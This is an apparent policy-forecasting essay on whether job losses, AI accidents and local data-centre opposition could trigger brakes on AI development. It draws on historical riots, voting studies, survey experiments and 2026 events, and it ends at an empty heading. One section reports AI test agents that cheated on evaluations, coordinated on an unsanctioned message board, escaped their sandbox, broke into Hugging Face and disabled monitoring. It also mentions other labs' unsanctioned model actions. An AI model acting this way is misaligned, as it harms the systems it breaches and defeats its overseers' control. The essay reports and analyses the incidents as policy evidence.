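Several things have to happen before job losses lead to limits on AI research. First, somebody has to build a model that can do the work. Employers then have to adopt it and cut jobs or wages, the people affected have to blame AI, and politicians have to feel enough pressure to act. Finally, the rule they pass has to slow the development of AI, not just its use. Most of the good evidence is about the middle steps, though much of the delay probably comes from the early ones.

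### From a capable model to a lost job

Employers can take decades to adopt a machine that replaces workers. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks, in 1786. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that early machines were expensive and unreliable, and that adoption sped up only after 1810. English farm workers began their revolt against the machines in August 1830, 44 years after the invention. AI should spread much faster, since a company can buy access to a model in an afternoon, but the company still has to reorganise the work, find out where the model fails and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

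Four years after the release of ChatGPT, visible job losses from AI in the United States are small. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges across the country in a typical month. The count misses jobs that employers never advertised because AI could do them. It also relies on companies' own explanations, and some may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may so far have added more jobs than it has visibly removed, though the new jobs rarely go to the people who lost theirs.

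Call centres show a clearer decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs. These jobs usually paid less, but unemployment figures don't capture that loss of income.

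The national unemployment rate can also fall because people leave the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, gives this as the reason the rate dropped to 4.0% in November 2026. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. One economist still called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted work had it. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. A modeller who used national unemployment to measure harm in a harm hazard would find little sign of AI in the rate, and could miss severe job losses in a few occupations.

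### From lost jobs to unrest

The Captain Swing riots in England in 1830–32 provide some of the best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause unrest. Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to locate threshing machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others.

This comparison could mislead, for instance because farmers may have bought fewer machines where they feared a riot. Caprettini and Voth avoided this problem by comparing parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were worth using only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to how rebellious their workers were. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had about as much unrest as other parishes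 before the machines spread.

By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The effect per actual machine was probably much smaller, because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mentioned one in only 36 of them.

The rise in unemployment behind the riots was modest. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. But threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, so the machines could hurt people who still had some work. The machines weren't the only cause. Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, and roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed.

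The link between machines and riots was much weaker where workers could find other jobs. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing centres, it was only a third as strong. *Rage against the machines*, a policy brief by Caprettini and Voth (2018), also found tentative evidence that generous poor relief weakened the link. Access to other jobs matters for AI because one model can learn many occupations at about the same time. A displaced call-centre worker may complain but move to an office job, unless AI is taking those jobs too. If it is, the same number of lost jobs could cause far more anger, which is the kind of disproportionate response that the self-regulation argument depends on.

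The army put down the riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and no law against threshing machines resulted. According to the 2018 brief, however, farmers in the affected areas avoided installing new machines afterwards, and patenting was lower closer to the violence. The 2020 article leaves these results out, so they deserve less weight. If they are right, unrest can slow a technology without legislation. The nearest equivalent for AI would be employers' fear of adopting it, which would slow deployment before it slowed development.

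### Who gets the blame

The spread of industrial robots gives an idea of how workers who lose out to machines vote. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared 3,108 American counties and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose more between 2012 and 2016 where exposure to robots had grown more. In their preferred estimate, each additional unit of exposure added 1.3 percentage points to Donald Trump's share. Exposure grew by 0.8 units in the average county, which implies a gain of about one point.

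Frey and colleagues calculate that Trump would have lost Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10% less, and would also have lost Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and the presidency if it had grown 95% less. These results depend heavily on how close the election was, since Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. Their main estimate uses the 1980 locations of robot-using industries to rule out more recent local shocks. A second version, based on robot adoption in Europe, became too imprecise to be useful once they added all their controls.

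Western Europe followed a similar pattern. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016, and used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to separate the effect of robots from that of local politics. Greater exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. Left-wing parties, which had traditionally promised to compensate those who lost out, gained nothing, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that the link held among individuals, even after accounting for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

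These voters were not necessarily voting for fewer robots. The 2019 paper notes that some nationalist platforms include taxes on companies that adopt robots, but their main appeal is a vague promise of protection. It also cites evidence that people favour trade barriers even when they have lost their jobs to technology. If Frey and colleagues are right, automation helped elect Trump, who campaigned on trade and immigration and has opposed slowing AI as president.

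Workers may be more likely to blame AI for job losses than they were to blame robots. Robots arrived in American factories during the same years as a surge in Chinese imports, and workers had trouble separating their effects. A translator whose client switches to a chatbot knows why the work disappeared and can often name the product.

So far, though, AI has moved American voters in a different direction than robots did. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that counties where employers were competing harder for AI workers moved towards the Democrats between 2020 and 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in this competition raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points. The researchers' explanation is that AI created local jobs, which led moderate voters to reward the party in the White House and attracted educated workers who lean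 left. Since they measured AI hiring and not displacement, the result may reverse once job losses outweigh gains.

### What people ask for

Researchers have also run randomized experiments to test whether learning about AI job losses changes what people want from government. Warnings about the economy as a whole have had little effect. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) studied 2,440 American adults, telling some that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 and giving a control group no such message. People who read about an earlier date were generally no more worried, nor were they more likely to support a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, those who received any of the warnings were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. Zhang had found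 much the same in three earlier experiments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019).

Support for limiting automation stayed about the same when the predicted date of mass job losses moved from 2060 to 2026, a far bigger change than most forecasters ever make. This counts against the expectation that shorter timelines will frighten voters into action.

A larger experiment found that warning people about AI's effects on work somewhat increased support for political intervention. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictional politician. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement,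 which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this by 6.7 percentage points.

People who wanted intervention didn't agree on what it should be. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. The options closest to slowing AI development were stronger regulation of big technology companies and breaking them up. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI.

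Information about a worker's own job may have a stronger effect. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos raised support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. When Golin and Rauh told workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, the workers became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan on retraining. The effect came mostly from people who had underestimated their risk. By contrast, *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* reports only modest average responses to news about how technology would affect routine or white-collar work.

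Demand for regulation won't necessarily grow as people watch AI do their jobs. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had working-age British adults use generative AI. The experience made them like the technology more and didn't make them feel more at risk, though it did increase their support for progressive social policy. Watching AI and using it can both change people's politics, but only watching it clearly led people towards restricting it.

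People who already see AI as a threat seem to prefer restrictions. In a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that this group favoured policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Beliefs about the threat also divided people along existing party lines, which could make it easier for one party to campaign on the issue and harder to pass legislation with votes from both.

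All these experiments are limited as evidence about a future crisis. A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for a year in which friends and relatives lose their jobs, and several of the experiments took place when AI could do much less than it can now. The null results are good evidence that warnings alone don't do much, but weaker evidence about how people will respond to actual job losses.

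### Compensation and protected professions

Even a government under heavy pressure could help displaced workers without slowing AI research. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. His reasons include job losses, dangerous misuse, government surveillance and national security. But the economic remedies he proposes in *The Coming AI Backlash* are income support, help with changing careers and taxes on the gains from AI. He also wants the government to be able to test models before release, and considers a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable.

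Compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI might be easier to afford than compensating those laid off in an ordinary recession. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI would destroy jobs while the economy grew rapidly, which would resemble the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese competition more than a recession. If AI put four million Americans out of work and the government paid each of them $40,000 a year, the payments would cost $160 billion a year. One extra percentage point of growth would add about $300 billion to a $30 trillion economy, so the payments would take roughly half of the first year's gain. Congress might not tax the winners that heavily, though, because growth also gives legislators a reason to leave the companies producing it alone.

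Workers in organised professions may get protection from AI instead of money. Lawyers, doctors and accountants each stand to lose a great deal from AI, while each of their clients would save only a little, so the professionals have more reason to lobby. Their licensing boards and associations can also lobby for them. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Hollywood writers won limits on AI through a strike in 2023, but in a private contract rather than through government policy.

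Rules like these are deployment brakes, which may delay development by only a few months, as in the earlier revenue example. They could also make a development brake less likely, because a lawyer whose profession is protected has less reason to support a general limit on AI. Each such rule could remove a well-connected group from the opposition. The remaining opponents would be the workers with the least political influence, such as freelancers and call-centre staff.

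Angry workers could still help to slow AI development by joining forces with people who want to slow it for other reasons. A candidate who promised to protect jobs and keep AI under control could appeal to both groups. Job losses would then add votes for a law based on safety fears, and modellers who looked only at labour laws would miss the effect.

### Whether the trigger fires in time

It takes time for a new model to cause job losses and for those losses to lead to regulation, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose employers need 18 months to adopt a model that can replace many workers. Large layoffs follow six months later, the next election comes a year after that, and a law takes another year to pass and come into force. The law would then begin to slow AI progress four years after the model appeared.

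In the earlier ten-step example, AGI takes 5 years in the fast world and 20 in the slow one. Suppose AI can replace many workers from the fifth step, halfway to AGI. The table shows when a brake would begin for different total delays.

| Delay from capable model to brake | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years before AGI | 9 years before AGI |
| 2 years | 6 months before AGI | 8 years before AGI |
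| 4 years | 1.5 years after AGI | 6 years before AGI |

If job losses take four years to slow AI, they do so only when progress is already slow, which leaves more time to prepare anyway. Leicht's argument requires the opposite. Fast progress may well cause more anger, but too late to slow AI. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could match top experts in nearly every field before 2028, a four-year process that began today would end more than two years after AGI.

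One reply is that people react before they lose their jobs. In a 2026 poll of about 2,500 working-class American voters, 73% worried that AI would eliminate jobs in the country and 62% that it would affect them or people close to them, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. An advocacy group commissioned the poll, but Battiston and colleagues found similar results in late 2024, when 66% of people expected AI to reduce employment. The Hollywood writers also went on strike before studios had replaced many of them. If fear can start the political process, the response doesn't have to wait for adoption and layoffs, and the delay falls from four years to two. The brake in the fast world would then begin six months before AGI.

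Fear of job losses has so far worked best for groups that were already organised and knew what they wanted. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that more alarming forecasts don't create much demand for restrictions among the general public. Fear can also fade if the predicted losses don't arrive. One group in their study read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, and that year is ending with unemployment at 4.0%.

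A modeller could therefore give job losses two separate hazard rates, one for triggering brakes on deployment and one for triggering brakes on development. The deployment rate could rise early, as soon as an organised profession feels threatened. The development rate should probably stay low until many people have lost work and been unable to find other jobs, with a wide range for how quickly it rises after that.

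## Accidents and misuse as triggers

An accident can change politics much faster than layoffs can, because it can become the main news story within a day. Accidents are therefore a more plausible way for fast AI progress to cause its own slowdown. Many forecasters look for a warning shot, meaning an accident or misuse of AI serious enough to change what the public or officials believe about the danger.

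The definition doesn't help with prediction, because an accident is a warning shot only if it changes somebody's beliefs, and nobody knows in advance whether the next accident will. A forecaster has to start from all serious accidents, including those people soon forgot, and estimate how many led to a brake.

### Focusing events and policy windows

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, studies "potential focusing events". These are sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Powerful groups therefore can't prepare their account in advance, which gives outsiders an unusual opportunity.

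Birkland compared how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers were ready to argue for better preparation. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why preparation matters. Problems come to officials' attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes, all largely independently of one another. A law becomes likely when somebody can attach a finished proposal to an urgent problem while politicians want to act. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it usually closes quickly because another crisis comes along or officials feel they have done enough.

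Congress had argued about oil-spill laws for more than a decade without agreeing when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. It then passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. The act required oil tankers to have double hulls, but some single-hulled ships could keep sailing until 2015. Congress moved faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001, putting airport screening under federal control in about ten weeks.

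### From an accident to a brake

An accident leads to a policy brake if people find out about it, they blame it on AI, somebody has a workable proposal, and opponents can't block that proposal. If the chances of these are 90%, 60%, 40% and 30%, each given the previous ones, the chance *q* that an accident leads to a brake is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 6.5%. Advocates who raised the chance of having a proposal ready from 40% to 80% would double *q*, while certainty that people would find out about the accident would raise it only to 7.2%.

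A worse accident could raise several of these chances at once. If they were 95%, 80%, 60% and 70%, *q* would be 32%. A modeller who used the same *q* for every accident would therefore overestimate the effect of small accidents and underestimate the effect of large ones.

Misuse differs from an accident mainly in who gets the blame. If a criminal uses AI to attack a hospital, people can blame the criminal, and the obvious remedy is to restrict who can use the model. One example of a deployment brake prompted by misuse is the European Union's ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban followed an outcry over images that users had made with the chatbot Grok, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026.

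### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to the agents' attempts to cheat on the test by finding answers elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

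The intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This is some evidence that the accident rate rises as models improve, which a trigger function based on accidents assumes.

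An OpenAI team saw early signs of the incident on 26 May, but the public didn't learn of it until 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, there might have been no announcement. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that almost everything known about the incident comes from a few documents, including OpenAI's own report. The incident therefore only partly fits Birkland's description, because voters and officials learned of it together, but OpenAI knew first and wrote much of the record.

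People also disagree about what to blame. Nguyen and colleagues argue that words like "rogue" shift responsibility from managers to machines. They see a failure of ordinary safeguards, for which the law can hold a company accountable. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July after partial repairs, and a final copy of the model was still running on 29 July, about nine weeks after the first signs.

The case against OpenAI's management is strong, but blaming one company makes a general limit on AI training less likely. If bad management caused the break-in, the natural remedy is to sue OpenAI. Limiting every company's training makes more sense if any company with such a model would face the same danger. OpenAI's own defence helps to support that view, because its spokesperson complained that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California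 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Some evidence supports the broader view. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Most of these actions involved an Anthropic model.

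In Kingdon's terms, the window opened before any specialists had finished a proposal for slowing development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the petition from AI company employees had more than 1,200 signatures a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The petition asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, which implies that those tools didn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes detailed proposals on cybersecurity but says only that proposals for pacing AI development will follow soon.

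### What slowed down, and for how long

The table shows the main responses, counting from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026.

| Date | Days after disclosure | Response | Direct effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 28 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training | Two weeks, partial |
| 26 August | 36 | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation | None |
| 20 September | 61 | OpenAI begins a second pause | 11 days |
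| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI | None yet |
| 4 December | 136 | Bloomberg reports that the EU plans formal investigations | None yet |

The first pause applied to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold after the two weeks. Smaller runs continued. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later releases.

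OpenAI began releasing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, although the company rated it a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were by then producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

OpenAI paused again after another model gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company made after July had proved insufficient. The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

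The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In Kokotajlo's simple timeline calculation, where AI's boost to coding doubles every five months, a complete halt of that length would set progress back by one sixth of a doubling. The real delay to OpenAI's research was probably shorter because much of its work continued, although the hold on the largest run could have lengthened the delay. The delay to AGI could be zero if another company reaches it first.

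New safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the activity it monitors. If monitoring took a tenth of the company's research compute, and that compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, the company would be about six weeks behind where it would otherwise be, for as long as monitoring used that share. The safeguards might also prevent accidents that would cause longer halts.

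Anthropic also slowed down after three incidents of its own. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It has since resumed most of the paused training.

There is little evidence that politicians pushed the companies into these pauses, so the pauses probably weren't policy brakes. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* mentions in its headline that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action, but OpenAI attributed its pause to the break-in and to early signs of Astra's hacking ability. Those signs would have been a reason to pause even without an accident. Forecasters could therefore include a separate hazard for voluntary pauses, which would start and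 end sooner than laws.

### The official response

Officials first responded with investigations. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several states. The states include Alabama, Montana and Florida, so the concern isn't limited to Democrats.

California went further and sued, asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could slow development if it restricted testing or training. The fines may matter less. California law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, Xinhua reports, and the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If each of the two defendants were fined once for each of 80 incidents, the fines would total $400,000. Liu puts OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion in the second quarter, so the company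 took in that much about every eight minutes. A court could find far more violations if, for example, it counted each user whom the company misled.

The EU's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could start as soon as December, according to Reuters' account of the Bloomberg report. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market or fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover. However, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the law's research exemption may be an obstacle, because some lawyers think it covers the tests that went wrong.

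### Laws that were already on the way

Several AI laws passed or took effect within about a year of the break-in, and it would be easy to credit the accident with too many of them:

- **California's SB 53:** Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.
- **New York's RAISE Act:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the amendments described earlier also came before the break-in.
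- **Illinois's SB 315:** the governor signed it in July 2026, but Illinois legislators normally finish their session in May, so they had almost certainly passed it before the public knew of the break-in. It requires annual independent audits from 2028.
- **The EU's enforcement powers:** these began on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the EU had set the date two years earlier.

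These cases show that legislators will regulate AI without a major accident, as long as the rules mostly concern disclosure, audits and security. None of them is good evidence that accidents cause legislation. American states also had some political protection. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The laws could still make later accidents more consequential. The EU would be using powers it already had to investigate the break-in, as in the earlier example of a law that goes unused until an accident. California didn't need a new law, since its suit relies on general rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

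On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, an amendment took effect that postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The EU had been working on the delay for months, so it wasn't a reaction to the break-in. But if the break-in had seriously alarmed EU officials, somebody might have tried to reverse the decision. The postponed duties mostly concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring, so the delay is stronger evidence about limits on deployment than about limits on training.

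### A ban in Congress and a president opposed

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest of any American bill to a full halt on AI development. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems that already exist.

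The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The Democrats' victory in the midterms might help a new version get a hearing, but President Trump still opposes slowing AI development, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

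Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend as a response to a specific danger, but it would still need Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority. Trump could also change his mind after a worse accident, and he could issue an emergency order much faster than Congress could pass a law.

The lack of a development brake so far is only weak evidence that accidents don't cause brakes. Suppose a modeller gave the break-in a 20% chance of leading to one, equally likely to begin at any time in the following 18 months. After four and a half months without a brake, the modeller should lower that chance only to about 16%. A law prompted by the break-in would pass in December 2027 if it took as long as the Oil Pollution Act did. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably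 exist by then.

### Repeated accidents

Several small accidents could trigger a response that a single one could not. A company can blame one accident on bad luck, but that explanation becomes less convincing each time. OpenAI's second incident showed that its first repairs were inadequate, and the company responded with a lasting restriction, which Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

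The public could also get used to accidents. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year but get much less attention than a single plane crash. Birkland's definition requires focusing events to be uncommon, so AI escapes might stop qualifying if they happened every month. Even after the first escape, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed within a week or so of OpenAI's disclosure that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

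A grievance model can represent both patterns. In a simple example, a brake begins when grievance reaches 4, and grievance doesn't fade. If each accident adds 1, the fourth triggers a brake. If the first adds 1 and each later accident adds only 70% as much as the one before, total grievance approaches 3.3 and never reaches 4. Modellers therefore can't simply add up incident reports when people habituate. A much larger accident could still push grievance past the threshold, so habituation to small escapes doesn't rule out a strong reaction to a disaster.

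### More secrecy, or a faster race

Accidents may also lead companies to publish less, because their publications can be used as evidence against them. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own publications, including its report that agents could disable monitoring. But withholding information is risky too, since the state also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

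Altman said OpenAI would give independent researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Secrecy would make people less likely to find out about the next accident, and so lower *q*, without making the accident itself less likely.

An accident that demonstrates a powerful capability may also make governments want more of it. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, Congress tightened controls on dangerous pathogens, but it also greatly increased spending on biodefence, so more laboratories worked with these pathogens. The Hugging Face break-in could support a similar argument. OpenAI says there is a brief period in which AI can favour defenders over attackers, and it wants governments to give defenders advanced AI.

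A forecast that includes only the restrictions that follow accidents would overstate the delay to AGI if accidents also prompt spending that speeds it up. Suppose one accident in ten leads to a six-month halt, and half of all accidents prompt extra spending that brings AGI forward by one month. On average, the halts delay AGI by 0.6 months per accident and the spending brings it forward by 0.5, so the net delay is about three days per accident.

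## Opposition to data centres

Data centres can turn people against AI even without an accident or layoffs, because they are large and people live near them. More computing power takes more land, electricity and cooling water. A one-gigawatt data centre at full power uses as much electricity as about 800,000 average American homes. Residents notice the construction, the noise and their electricity bills, and they complain to councils and regulators that can refuse permits. If enough projects stall, computing power grows more slowly, which slows AI progress.

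The trigger function for this opposition takes megawatts as its input rather than capability, so neighbours would have nothing new to object to if a company made its models twice as good through better software alone. The opposition is still endogenous, because AI's commercial success pays for the construction. The resulting slowdown comes from many local decisions with no single start date, so a modeller may find it easier to subtract a percentage from the growth of compute than to estimate a hazard rate. It affects development and deployment together, since companies train and run their models in data centres.

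### Blocked and delayed projects

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report. That is roughly the same value as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, found active opposition groups in 49 states. It counted fewer projects in the second quarter, 45 worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

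Outright cancellations are rarer. Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community pushback in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a much smaller estimate. It says the bans have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. Both sets of figures can be right. Many towns ban data centres that nobody has proposed, a trend that Data Center Watch (2026) describes from Alaska to Florida in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, and a developer whose project a council blocks may build it in the next county. The dollar totals are hard to convert into computing power, because chips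 cost more than the building around them and announcements differ in whether they include the chips. For a forecast, gigawatts that come online late are a better measure than the number of bans or the value of disputed projects.

States have moved more slowly than towns. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of imposing one. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reports that the state's legislature approved a one-year halt on permits in June. Governor Kathy Hochul started a one-year pause in July, and by December a stricter bill was on its way to her, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far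 Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

Legislators have also become less eager to attract data centres. Bernard (2026) tracked bills on behalf of an environmental justice group and found, in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, that the share offering new or larger incentives fell from 32% to 11% in a year.

### Electricity prices

The clearest evidence that data centres raise electricity costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and New Jersey. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9 billion, nearly two thirds of the total cost, to existing and expected data centres, so households started paying for some data centres before they were built.

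Across US states, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that retail electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. New customers can share the fixed costs of a grid with spare capacity. This may change once a utility has to build new power stations and lines for them, and the study mostly covers years before the largest AI projects.

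What people blame for high electricity prices may matter more politically than what economists can show. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, told Siegel (2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*) that electricity prices were "skyrocketing" and that half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected major projects. Republicans also want to be seen responding. *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs* (Merino, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that the House passed in September.

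### Opposition or shortages

Many data centre projects would face delays even without public opposition. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, so developers will not build all of them. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoriums are.

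These shortages remove much of the effect of local opposition. Suppose developers propose 100 gigawatts of data centres, but there is only enough equipment for 40. If opponents block 30 gigawatts, 70 remain, and developers can still build 40. Opposition reduces the amount built only if it blocks more than 60 gigawatts, or if it blocks the sites that already have a grid connection. Likewise, a one-year moratorium doesn't delay a project if the developer would have spent 18 months waiting for transformers anyway, provided the developer can keep its place in the queue.

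The AI Futures Model already allows for such shortages, so to avoid counting the same delay twice, a forecaster should add to its dates only the extra delay that opposition causes.

### The midterms and what the winners proposed

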